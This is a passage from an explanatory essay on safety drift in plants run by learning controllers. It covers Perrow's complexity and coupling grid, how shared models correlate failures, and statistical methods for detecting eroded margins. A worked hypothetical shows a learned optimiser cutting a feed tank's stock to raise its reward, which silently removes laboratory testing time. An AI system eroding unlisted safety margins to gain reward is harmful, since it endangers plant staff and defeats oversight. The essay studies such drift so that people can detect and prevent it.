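| 1.2 | 1.2 | 54% | Growing swings |

In the last row, either learner would settle if the other stayed fixed. The swings grow because both respond fully to the same error. Testing the controller with an operator who does not adapt, or with a simulated operator that follows fixed rules, would not reveal the growing swings.

Drift is harder to see. Once h and a add up to 1, there is no shortfall for either learner to correct, so many divisions of the work look equally good. A slight preference for less effort might then lower the operator's share by 0.02 after each disturbance. With p = q = 0.3, the shortfall stays at about 3%, while the operator's share falls by a net 0.01 each time and the controller's rises by the same amount. An operator who began with half the work would be doing none of it after about 50 disturbances. The temperature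 record would barely change, but if the controller then failed, the operator would be out of practice at taking over.

Real operators do not adjust by a fixed fraction, and they can talk to engineers, so this model cannot predict how quickly a particular crew would change. It does show that judging the operator and the automation by their joint performance is not enough. The pilot of the X-15-3, for example, could not adjust sensibly to a gain he could not see.

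### Making co-adaptation safer

Mutual adjustment can help. A controller that learns which alarms an operator finds useful could leave her more time for the important ones, and an operator who learns where the controller performs badly can watch it there. Early training with automation may also make people better at the job. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software got better results in later colonoscopies, although the study covered only six doctors.

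For co-adaptation to improve safety, the controller needs evidence that the operator judged a change. It could require her to accept or reject each new set point rather than count silence as approval, much as the ENEOS operators did before their controller took over the column. Accepting can also become a habit, as it can for drivers who nudge the steering wheel to show they are paying attention. Engineers could therefore occasionally propose a set point that she should reject, and see whether she does, without applying it.

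The operator needs a reference that does not move with the controller. A screen could show the original 90 °C and the total change since then beside the current set point. A fixed cap would limit the damage if she ignored the display. Engineers could also stop the controller from adapting while the crew gets used to a new version. This sets q to zero for that time and prevents the growing swings in the table. Regular shifts without the controller would keep operators in practice and let managers measure their unaided skill.

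The percentages from drivers and endoscopists cannot be assumed to apply to power stations, water works or chemical plants, where control-room operators usually work in teams, follow formal procedures and may wait months for a serious disturbance. The ENEOS controller's first 35 days without a manual takeover could mean that it never needed correcting or that the operators had stopped looking for reasons to correct it. To find out which, a plant would have to record how often operators checked the controller, which changes they rejected and how well they ran the process without it, and compare those records over several years.

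## Can a classification by complexity and coupling describe a system that keeps changing?

When tasks move between a crew and its controller, the two depend on each other in new ways, even if nobody has altered the plant. Perrow's two scales, interactive complexity and coupling, rate this kind of dependence, but his chart places each kind of system at a single point.

### Perrow's grid

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that engineers cannot make some systems safe by adding warnings and safeguards, because the additions make the system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. His main case was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where about half of the reactor's core melted in 1979. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The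 operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Interactions are linear when a failure affects other parts in an expected order. A stoppage halfway along an assembly line holds up the later stations but has no unexpected effects elsewhere. Interactions are complex when parts share connections, feed back on one another or sit close together, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one. Operators may also have poor information. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, according to *Sources of technology failure* (2023), the level instrument on a tower measured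 only up to ten feet, and the operators did not know that the liquid had passed 80 feet.

Coupling is tight when a process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and there is little spare stock, equipment or staff. Plotting complexity against coupling gives a grid with four quadrants.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
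| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Trouble in a university can be hard to predict, but a dean can delay a decision or find a substitute teacher. When part of a dam fails, engineers have little time to act, but they can usually tell what went wrong. In systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow calls the result a system accident, and also a "normal" one, because it follows from how the system is built, even if it is very rare. Most accidents instead come from a component failure that people could have prevented.

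In the purest system accident, nobody is under pressure to produce more and nobody does anything seriously wrong. Production pressure matters to Perrow because it causes more of the small failures that can combine into an accident. His theory therefore explains why systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are dangerous, while Rasmussen's explains how an organisation under pressure might move toward danger.

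Perrow wanted society to abandon, scale back or redesign the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), he proposed splitting systems into units joined by monitored links, and accepted that this would be less efficient. He thought better management could reduce the danger only to a limited extent, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling favours central control, which can respond quickly and in a fixed way, while complexity favours local control, because the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of understanding an unexpected failure.

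### Does the grid predict accidents?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made some of the strongest criticisms in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argued that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly, seems wrong in some crucial respects and gives little help with policy. Perrow's own judgements support the point about coverage. He did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as true system accidents, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

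Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, compared Perrow's grid with accident records. The grid rates nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining is rated as loosely coupled but has a long history of deaths. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as counterexamples, because Perrow rated manufacturing as linear and loosely coupled. But his chart lists chemical plants separately, as complex and tightly coupled, so that part of the criticism is mistaken.

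The high death rate in mining does not contradict Perrow, because he distinguished between types of accident and expected mines to have many component failures. He also explained the shortage of disasters by saying that several conditions have to coincide to cause one. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the wind, the surrounding population and the lack of warning did not combine in the same way in any of them. The political scientist Scott Sagan likewise found many near misses with nuclear weapons. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test, because a long safe record can always be attributed to luck.

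The way Perrow placed systems on the chart is a more serious problem. He admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's coupling partly from how often it had accidents, in which case the chart would match the accident record by construction. He also gave every system in an industry the same position. Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers choose how tightly to couple a design, and that spacecraft designers use very loosely coupled designs even though Perrow put space missions in the tight half. They recommend rating each actual design. An assessor would then rate the example reactor on its cooling, storage and controls instead of giving it the usual score for a chemical plant.

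In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also use less hazardous materials or decouple the parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart.

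Perrow used the same example. He wrote that air traffic control had been more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became feasible, and that almost all systems that began in the complex, tightly coupled corner of his grid had since become more linear or more loosely coupled. So he did not think positions on the grid were permanent. The changes he described mostly made systems safer and were visible in new rules and designs. Drift makes systems less safe and may happen without any change in design.

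### Two attempts to measure complexity

Frederick Wolf tried to replace Perrow's judgement with a calculation. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that researchers had tested the theory very few times since 1984. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes Wolf's method. He represented a refinery as processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where they connect and where operators monitor and control the flow. From these he calculated an index of the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries that were both highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases, fires and explosions.

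Perrow welcomed this research as support for his theory, and it answers the complaint that nobody could measure complexity. However, the index works only for refineries. It also tends to rise with size, and a larger refinery has more equipment that can leak, so the effects of complexity and size are hard to separate.

In Sammarco's own method, which is for computer systems, an analyst graphs which variables in a system's requirements depend on which others, then counts features such as the number of independent paths through the graph. Sammarco had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. Five of his 15 measures correlated with how predictable, observable or usable people found the system, and all three qualities declined as complexity rose. The experiment shows that an analyst can estimate from a specification how confusing a system will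 be, but it did not measure accidents.

Both methods start from a description of the design, so they could miss what a controller learns later. Suppose the reactor's plant has 20 sensors and five valves. With five PID loops, each valve depends on one sensor, which makes five links. A neural network that uses every sensor to control every valve has 100. An assessor who counted links would record a large increase in complexity when the network went into service. The count would then stay at 100, however much retraining changed the strength of each link. If retraining made the coolant valve depend heavily on the pressure at the feed pump, a faulty pressure sensor that might have had no effect before could now overheat the reactor.

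Engineers could measure this by changing each reading slightly in a simulator, recording how far each valve moves, and repeating the test after every update. The results would depend on the temperature and feed rate, so they would need to run the test under several combinations of the two.

Changes made by people also make a rating out of date. Hopkins, quoted in *Sources of technology failure*, cites a study of American refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest, because their complexity had built up over years of modifications. But people can see a new pipe and add it to the plant's drawings, whereas the drawings don't show a changed weight in a neural network.

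### Coupling that changes within hours

Coupling can also change much faster than a refinery ages. *Going Solid*, a paper by Richard Cook and Jens Rasmussen, describes this happening in hospitals. The title is nuclear operators' slang for a boiler that has filled with water. With no steam left to cushion changes in pressure, the boiler becomes hard to control. A hospital goes solid when it runs out of spare beds. Departments that barely affected each other a day earlier then have to wait for one another. Surgeons cannot start an operation until a patient leaves intensive care, and that patient cannot leave until a ward discharges someone else.

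Suppose a hospital has 20 intensive care beds, and the number of patients who need one follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent arrivals. If 14 patients need a bed on average, demand reaches 20 about 8% of the time. If the average rises to 18, that happens about 35% of the time. Raising average demand by less than a third makes the tightly coupled state more than four times as common.

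A yearly average can hide this. According to *Bed Blocking by Hospitalized Patients Awaiting Admission to Intramural Aftercare*, average occupancy reveals little about changes between seasons or from hour to hour, and it is a misconception that one figure, such as 85%, is right for every hospital. Spare capacity also has disadvantages. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units* reports that extra people and equipment stop disruption from spreading but also create more interactions, and that staff may come to trust the extra protection too much. So loosening the coupling can make a system more complex.

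Snook found a similar change in the Black Hawk case, where units that had worked almost independently for years suddenly needed a common procedure. Dulac and colleagues note that an aircraft carrier can delay or divert aircraft in peacetime, which gives its crew slack, but that in war the crew also has to meet demands for speed. The carrier would therefore need different ratings for peace and war.

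Perrow had a long dispute with a school that studied what it called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, and held that good training and attention to small problems can prevent accidents in hazardous systems. In 2009, Paul Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia proposed that taking time into account could settle the dispute. They argued that the two sides seem to disagree because they look at the path to an accident at different points in time. They accepted that this did not make either theory easier to refute.

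### A storage tank that shrinks from 12 hours to 3

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how an optimiser could tighten coupling without any redesign. A unit upstream of the reactor makes its feed, and a tank between them normally holds enough to run the reactor for 12 hours. The upstream unit stops 20 times a year for an average of two hours. Most stops are short and a few are long, so the chance that one lasts more than t hours is

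e^(−t/2)

With 12 hours of feed in the tank, only 0.25% of stops last long enough to starve the reactor, which would happen about once in 20 years.

Now the plant installs a learned optimiser and rewards it for production minus the cost of holding stock. Each month's version keeps an hour less in the tank, until three hours of stock remain. About 22% of stops then outlast the stock, and the reactor runs out of feed four or five times a year. It loses an average of two hours of production each time, or nine hours a year, which is 0.1% of its output. The optimiser's data are accurate, and if holding nine fewer hours of stock saves more than the lost production is worth, the smaller stock is the right choice both economically and by the optimiser's own measure.

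The reward leaves out the restarts. A crew that used to restart the reactor after a feed failure once in 20 years now does it every two or three months, and a restart is harder to control than steady running.

The tank had also given the laboratory time to test the feed. Suppose a test for an impurity that speeds up the reaction takes five hours, and feed leaves the tank in the order it arrived. When the tank held 12 hours of stock, the result came seven hours before the feed reached the reactor. With three hours of stock, contaminated feed enters the reactor two hours before the result arrives, and the temperature may rise toward 100 °C. Nobody had listed the tank as a safety device, because the engineers had installed it to keep production going.

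The plant has therefore moved toward both tighter coupling and greater complexity. The units have less slack between them, and a fault in one can now affect the temperature in the other. This fits Dulac and colleagues' view that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. But the tank, pipes and valves are the same, so an index like Wolf's, which counts them, would not change.

A manager could also have cut the stock to three hours. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between the resources a refinery had and its accidental releases. He suggested that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the process itself. But a manager who made this cut would probably have to tell the people who ran the reactor, and one of them might have mentioned the laboratory.

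A more useful rating would compare the slack with the time people need. Dividing the hours of stock by the five hours for the test gives 2.4 at the start and 0.6 at the end. The ratio falls below 1 in the eighth month, and the protection disappears. An assessor who recalculated the ratio once a year would find out four months late, or almost a year late if the optimiser removed an hour of stock each day. The assessor also has to know that the laboratory matters, and no rating method guarantees that they will.

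### One model at many plants

Suppose a company runs 20 plants far apart, each with its own controller, and each controller has a 1% chance a year of developing a serious fault. If the faults are independent, there is about an 18% chance that at least one plant has a fault in a given year and practically no chance that all 20 do. If the company instead uses one model everywhere, with the same 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance of any fault in a given year falls to 1%, but a fault affects all 20 plants. The average number of faulty plants is 0.2 a year in both cases, so an assessor who rated the plants one at a time would see no difference.

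Kolt and colleagues describe this effect for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that companies adapt to many tasks. These models are expensive to train and cheap to reuse, so a small defect in one can reach many users and cause correlated failures. Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems in closed or weakly connected settings to pose less risk. A shared controller could also be safer than 20 separate ones if experience from all the plants helped its developers find faults and so lower the 1%.

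Many people feared that date errors in computers would set off a worldwide chain of failures at the start of the year 2000. Cash machines, traffic lights and some power plants did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that his theory suits single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to each other. Twenty plants with the same controller can still fail together without any pipe or cable between them, which suggests why shared models matter.

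Releasing an update to all the plants at once tightens the coupling further. If one plant has to stop, the others can usually supply its customers, but not if the same update has stopped them too. The company also cannot compare plants on the new version with plants on the old one. Even a sound update can cause trouble if it makes every plant respond to the same signal. If a price rise led each of the 20 plants to cut its electricity use by 5 megawatts in the same minute, the grid operator would face a sudden 100-megawatt drop in demand. Rasmussen gave an early example of such coupling when he blamed computerised trading for part of the turbulence on Wall Street in 1987.

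Perrow later became concerned about concentration. In *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, published in The Montreal Review, he connects his research on how hundreds of American railroads merged into a few giants with his later work on the vulnerability of systems that can cause catastrophes. His grid, however, has no scale for how many sites depend on the same supplier.

### Who has applied these theories to AI?

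Matthijs Maas, in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018), argued that even narrow AI applications are often opaque parts of tightly coupled networks, so their failures can spread quickly and be hard to contain or even detect in time. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied Perrow's framework to AI, predicted that algorithms would increasingly interact directly with one another, and concluded that a normal accident was only a matter of time.

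Their argument has the same weakness as Perrow's, because no accident-free period could disprove it. It also concerns AI as a whole, although a frozen model that spots faulty pumps and an optimiser that controls feed, storage and cooling belong in different parts of the grid.

Kolt and colleagues draw on the broader science of complex systems, which also covers insect colonies and financial markets. In one of their examples, a malfunctioning AI system at a wastewater plant could release untreated water and harm people and marine life well beyond the plant. The damage could spread further if AI controlled the water supply that cools the data centres running AI. They recommend that regulators be ready to act early and revise their rules as the technology changes, which suits a changing system better than a single classification does. But their examples are mostly hypothetical, and they do not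 measure how far any particular system has drifted.

Researchers have applied drift theory less in this field. The closest work is Krasnovsky's proposal for measuring Rasmussen's boundaries in software, but it concerns the teams and services that keep software running rather than learning controllers.

### How human and machine drift compare

There is a good case that machine-driven drift is nothing new. Rasmussen's model applies equally well to a learning algorithm and a crew, with the algorithm's reward as the gradient. Rasmussen also expected information technology to couple systems more tightly. An assessor can rescore a system on Perrow's grid whenever the system changes, so an outdated classification is the fault of people who score it only once.

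Drift caused by people can also be fast, spread across sites and happen without a decision, the three features cited by those who think machine-driven drift is different. A hospital becomes tightly coupled within hours when it fills up. The committees that lengthened the lubrication intervals in Dekker's case set standards for many airlines, so their decisions could change practice at many sites. Rasmussen's crews could approach a limit without anyone deciding that they should. Machine-driven drift can also involve a decision, as when the optimiser's developers chose to reward it for holding less stock.

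Speed still matters in practice. Rasmussen observed in 1997 that technology was changing faster than management, and that laws and regulations lagged further behind. A controller that updates itself every minute widens that gap greatly, and rescoring its complexity and coupling each year would not help much. If 20 plants run copies of the same controller, the copies may all drift the same way, and a manager who compared the plants would find nothing unusual. Human crews who drift separately will probably end up in different places, and the differences may alert somebody.

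| | Drift by people | Drift by a learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often months to decades | Minutes to years, depending on how often it updates |
| Spread | Habits vary between sites, but a common rule can change them all | One update can change every site at once |
| Decision | Many small choices | Developers choose the reward and the learning rule, but perhaps nobody chooses the movement |
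| Traceability | Memories and partial records | Every version and its data, if the plant keeps them |
| Reversal | New training, supervision and time | A saved version takes minutes to restore, but its effects can last |

Changes in a learning controller may be easier to trace than changes in human practice. Leveson's team could only infer how AWACS crews came to skip helicopter handovers. If a plant saves every version of its controller, engineers can run the old versions in a simulator and find the month when the stock fell below five hours.

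Saved versions could also correct a fault that Perrow saw in accident investigations. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them without checking how many plants had both conditions and no accident. Logs from 20 plants would let them check. However, a log of changed weights does not show why they changed, whereas investigators can at least ask an operator for her reasons, even if hindsight affects her answer.

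Engineers can restore a machine's earlier behaviour from a file, unlike a crew's former habits, but only if somebody has kept the old version, as the staff at Yokkaichi planned to do. Restoring the optimiser would not refill the tank. If the upstream unit can make 5% more feed than the reactor uses, replacing nine hours of stock takes 180 hours, or seven and a half days. Until the stock passes five hours, the reactor is still using feed that the laboratory has not finished testing.

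## Can a slow loss of safety margin be detected in time?

Engineers can restore an old version of a controller within minutes, but somebody first has to notice that the margin has shrunk. In the storage tank example, the optimiser could run down the stock for months because nobody checked whether it still covered the five hours the laboratory needed. The plant's production figures looked normal or better throughout.

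### What to measure

Accidents at a single plant are too rare to reveal a slow loss of margin. Suppose a reactor's chance of a runaway reaction is 1 in 1,000 a year, and drift raises it to 1 in 100. The chance of a decade without a runaway reaction falls only from 99% to about 90%, so a clean record is little evidence that the risk has stayed low. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) argues that counting events is useful only if they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A regulator can track the death rate across an industry, but a single site may go many years without a death.

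Injuries are more common than major accidents, but most come from falls, vehicles and other hazards that have little to do with the chemical process. Hopkins gives the example of Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia. Before an explosion there, the plant had an impeccable injury record, but Esso managed its major hazards poorly.

Output error, the gap between the temperature and the set point, can stay small while the safety margin shrinks. If a controller raises its own set point and holds the reactor there, the error does not grow. In the ageing catalyst example, the temperature stayed at 90 °C all year while the reactor became unstable.

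The table lists better measures. In it, g is the multiplier from the two-parameter reactor. It multiplies any deviation from the target each minute, and the reactor becomes unstable when g falls below −1.

| Measure | In the reactor | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to each limit | Degrees between the set point and 100 °C, divided by the standard deviation | Dirt in the cooling jacket has lowered the true limit |
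| Demands on protections | How often the temperature reaches the 95 °C alarm or the 98 °C shutdown | Somebody has raised the trip point or disconnected the sensor |
| Recovery time | Minutes until a 1 °C deviation shrinks to 0.1 °C | The reactor runs so steadily that there is nothing to recover from |
| Stability margin | How far g is from −1 | Engineers estimate g from an outdated model |
| Distance from a frozen reference version | How differently the current and original controllers would set the valve for the same readings | The plant changes and the controller does not |

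The oil and chemical industries already count demands on their safety systems. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* (third edition, 2021) sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for public reporting and cover process-safety events, such as releases of hazardous material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at individual plants. Examples for Tier 3 in CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) include excursions beyond a safe operating limit, demands on safety systems, failed inspections of vessels and pipes, and smaller leaks. Tier 4 covers how well the plant runs its safety management.

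CCPS notes that when a company starts a near-miss programme, a rise in reports is at first a good sign, because it shows that staff have become more alert. A computer that logs every demand on the shutdown system avoids this ambiguity. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends two indicators for each protection, one from routine checks, such as the share of alarm tests done on time, and one from failures in use. HSE also warns that audits can be too infrequent to detect rapid change, which is a serious problem if a controller retrains every week.

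These indicators were not designed for learning controllers. The closest of CCPS's near-miss examples is loading the wrong software configuration into a control system. A correctly installed update that raised the set point by a degree would not count as a near miss until the temperature left its permitted range.

### A set point that rises by 0.04 °C a day

Suppose a learned controller starts with the set point of 93.8 °C from the earlier back-off calculation and raises it by 0.04 °C a day. The temperature varies around the set point with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a monitor takes one reading a day. This example leaves out the alarm and shutdown for now.

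One monitor compares each reading with the average of the previous 30 days and sounds an alarm if the reading is three standard deviations, or 6 °C, higher. Those 30 readings are on average 15.5 days old, so the drift of 0.04 °C a day adds about 0.6 °C to the gap. The added gap stays the same however long the drift continues, so the drift never triggers the alarm by itself. An unusually hot reading would trigger it about once in eight months, but this is no more likely on day 150 than on day 31.

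A second monitor always compares the reading with the original 93.8 °C.

| Day | Set point | Average gap from the previous 30 days | Average gap from the fixed baseline | Readings above 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.8 °C | 0.6 °C | 2 °C | 2% |
| 100 | 97.8 °C | 0.6 °C | 4 °C | 14% |
| 150 | 99.8 °C | 0.6 °C | 6 °C | 46% |

With the fixed baseline, the average gap reaches the alarm threshold on day 150, when the set point is only 0.2 °C below the limit. Random variation would usually push a single reading over the threshold by about day 60, but a crew could easily dismiss one hot reading.

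If the controller has an explicit set point, engineers can read it without using statistics, and a rule that allowed a total rise of 0.5 °C without approval would raise an alarm on day 13. But some learned controllers move the valves directly and have no set point, so engineers have to infer the usual temperature from noisy readings.

Suppose the plant also counts the days when its reading exceeds 98 °C, the shutdown temperature. It would find about one in the first month, four in the second and eight in the third. This count needs no baseline of normal behaviour, because the shutdown temperature is fixed. However, if the plant counts shutdowns instead and a maintenance team has disconnected the sensor, the count drops to zero and the plant appears safe.

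### Earlier alarms or fewer false ones

A cumulative-sum chart, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable one at a time. For the reactor, with x as today's temperature, the rule could be

new S = max(0, old S + (x − 93.8)/2 − 0.5)

with an alarm when S exceeds 5. The division by 2 converts the excess into standard deviations, and the 0.5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. While the reactor stays at 93.8 °C, the allowance keeps pulling S back to zero. Once the average rises by more than 1 °C, the excesses outweigh the allowance and S grows.

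If the readings are independent and normally distributed, this chart typically detects the creep after about six weeks, when the set point has reached 95.5 °C. An alarm triggered by a single reading 6 °C above the baseline would typically take over two weeks longer and give more false alarms, about one every two years instead of one every two and a half. But with the set point at 95.5 °C, about 1.2% of readings already exceed 100 °C, which is 12 times the accepted rate.

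Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 cuts the average delay in detecting a sudden rise of 2 °C from about ten days to eight, but it makes false alarms nearly three times as frequent, at one every 11 months. A company that ran the same chart at 20 plants would get a false alarm about every 17 days.

The chart also needs a fixed baseline. If engineers replaced 93.8 °C with the average of the previous 30 days, the drift would add only 0.3 standard deviations a day. This is less than the allowance of 0.5, so S would keep returning to zero.

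The delay in detecting a drift depends on the number of readings. If the controller raised its set point by 0.04 °C an hour, the reactor would reach 99.8 °C in just over six days, and a monitor that takes one reading a day would have only six by then. Hourly readings would help if they were independent, but one hot afternoon can affect several in a row and set off a false alarm.

Other methods compare the whole distribution of recent data with a reference sample, so they can also detect a wider spread when the average is unchanged. One is the maximum mean discrepancy:

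MMD² = ‖average of φ(x) over recent data − average of φ(x) over reference data‖²

Here φ turns each reading into a list of features. If the only feature is the temperature itself, the formula gives the squared difference between the two samples' averages. Larger samples reveal smaller changes but take longer to collect. With 30 daily readings in each sample, a three-deviation test can detect a difference of about 1.5 °C between the averages. Detecting a difference half that size would require 120 readings in each sample.

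### Checking every day without constant false alarms

If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, engineers who run it on fresh data every day for 150 days are almost certain to get at least one. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period, even if engineers look at the results every day and decide when to stop.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use this idea to check a model that classifies images. Their system picks a random sample of recent cases, obtains the correct answers and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate:

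U = error rate in the sample + r

The allowance r shrinks as the sample grows. It is set so that, with 95% probability, the true error rate for the recent period never exceeds the upper bound U throughout the run. If U rises above 20%, the system stops relying on the model's predictions.

The stronger guarantee requires more checking. In a simple version of the calculation, engineers need 67 checked cases for a single bound with r at 15 percentage points. For the bound to hold through 150 separate checks, they need 178 cases each time. Showing that an error rate is very low takes even more cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 reading in 1,000 exceeds the reactor's limit, engineers would need about 3,000 independent readings without a violation, which would take about eight years at one reading a day.

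Lamaakal and colleagues tested their system on three streams of images. The first, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from different hospitals, and the second, DomainNet, contains photographs, sketches and paintings. The third is artificial and combines a sudden loss of image quality, a gradual change in what the labels mean, and a change that affects only a minority of images. The table gives delays in steps of the stream.

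| Stream | Response to drift | Detection delay | Recovery time | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Alarms only | 22 | 210 | 46 |
| Camelyon17 | Scheduled retraining | 35 | 96 | 9 |
| Camelyon17 | Full system with the error bound | 20 | 62 | 0 |
| DomainNet | Alarms only | 28 | 260 | 63 |
| DomainNet | Scheduled retraining | 40 | 132 | 14 |
| DomainNet | Full system with the error bound | 24 | 88 | 1 |
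| Artificial | Alarms only | 16 | 185 | 52 |
| Artificial | Scheduled retraining | 25 | 92 | 10 |
| Artificial | Full system with the error bound | 15 | 58 | 0 |

The full system detected drift only slightly sooner than the one that only raised alarms, but it recovered about three times as fast. In these tests, most of the lost time came after detection. The results do not separate sudden from gradual drift, so they don't show how well the system would detect gradual drift like the creeping set point.

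### Changed data and lost safety are different things

A new supplier's feedstock might make the reaction milder, so the reactor needs a fifth less cooling water. A test on the coolant data would raise an alarm even though the reactor had become safer. If the plant gets many such alarms, its staff may start to ignore them.

The margin can also shrink while the data barely change. If dirt in the cooling jacket lowers the maximum amount of heat the jacket can remove, normal running at 90 °C may need only a slightly wider valve opening. The loss becomes obvious only when the reactor needs full cooling. A test for changes in the data can therefore show engineers where to look, but they need a model of the hazard to judge whether a change matters.

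### Slower recovery as a warning

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach instability, which is called critical slowing down. If random disturbances of 0.1 °C reach the two-parameter reactor each minute, the temperature's standard deviation is 0.1/√(1 − g²), which also grows as g approaches −1.

| g | Time for a 1 °C deviation to shrink to 0.1 °C | Standard deviation of the temperature |
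|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 minutes | 0.12 °C |
| −0.9 | 22 minutes | 0.23 °C |
| −0.98 | 114 minutes | 0.50 °C |

Tracking the recovery time would have given useful warning in the ageing catalyst example. If the catalyst ages at a steady rate, g moves from −0.9 to −1 in about eight months. The recovery time doubles to 44 minutes about four months before the reactor becomes unstable, even though the average temperature never changes.

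The same measure would not detect the creeping set point, because g stays the same and the reactor recovers as quickly at 99.8 °C as at 93.8 °C. It would also give no warning of a coolant valve that suddenly jams, because recovery does not slow beforehand. The spread of the temperature can cause a false alarm, because it grows if the feed becomes more variable, even while g stays the same. Measuring recovery time directly avoids this problem.

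Even when the system does slow down, engineers can look for the wrong pattern. In this reactor the temperature alternates between too high and too low, so the correlation between successive readings falls toward −1, but engineers often expect it to rise toward 1. An hour of readings is also too short to reliably distinguish a g of −0.9 from −0.98, because with 60 readings at −0.9 the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. A full day of readings reduces the error to about 0.01.

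### Can a learned component report its own failure?

A monitor could track a learned component's confidence in its own outputs. The recent tests of such monitors used text, images or simulations. Neither these tests nor those by Lamaakal and colleagues involved a physical plant.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that detects toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text. A company may update the language model but keep the old classifier, so the researchers simulated an update by adding noise to the embeddings. The classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 85–90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors came with confidence above 0.8. An operator who monitored only average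 confidence might therefore have greatly underestimated the decline.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the smallest harmful change as a rotation of the embeddings by about 1 degree. But their formula adds noise separately to each of the 896 or 1,024 numbers in an embedding, which rotates it by more than 30 degrees. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can remain confident after it fails, but it does not show that a tiny update is enough to make it fail. Real updates may also change embeddings in more orderly ways than random noise does.

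An outside check can instead compare the incoming data with the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a leader. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and a method called SafeML measures how much the colours of each image differ from those of the training images. A Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence, takes in this measurement, the vehicle's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead.

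Without SafeML, the Bayesian network could still rate "fully safe" as the most likely state, at 42%, after the vehicle had misread a sign and was driving too fast. When SafeML flagged an image as unfamiliar, the probability of a critical failure of the sign reader rose from 4% to as much as 54%, and the vehicle switched to a more cautious mode. In two of the eight flagged cases reported, the sign reader had read the sign correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also report that SafeML sometimes missed real errors. They focused on images the sign reader had misread, so their results can't be used to estimate how often false alarms would interrupt normal driving.

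### How far has the controller moved?

Engineers can also measure how far a controller's parameters have moved from a frozen reference version. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, prove a bound of this kind for image classifiers. Here the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class, so the classifier makes a mistake when it falls below zero. If no score can change by more than C for each unit that the parameters move, then

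loss of margin ≤ 2 · C · distance moved

The bound has a factor of 2 because the correct score can fall while a wrong one rises. Li and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier that learned 100 image tasks one after another. At three points in training, the loss of margin correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with how much the classifier forgot of earlier tasks. Their training method pulls the parameters back whenever they move beyond a set distance. The classifier reached 73% accuracy across all the tasks with this method, but ended below 1% with a standard one. The bound holds only near the reference, and the researchers had to estimate C from data.

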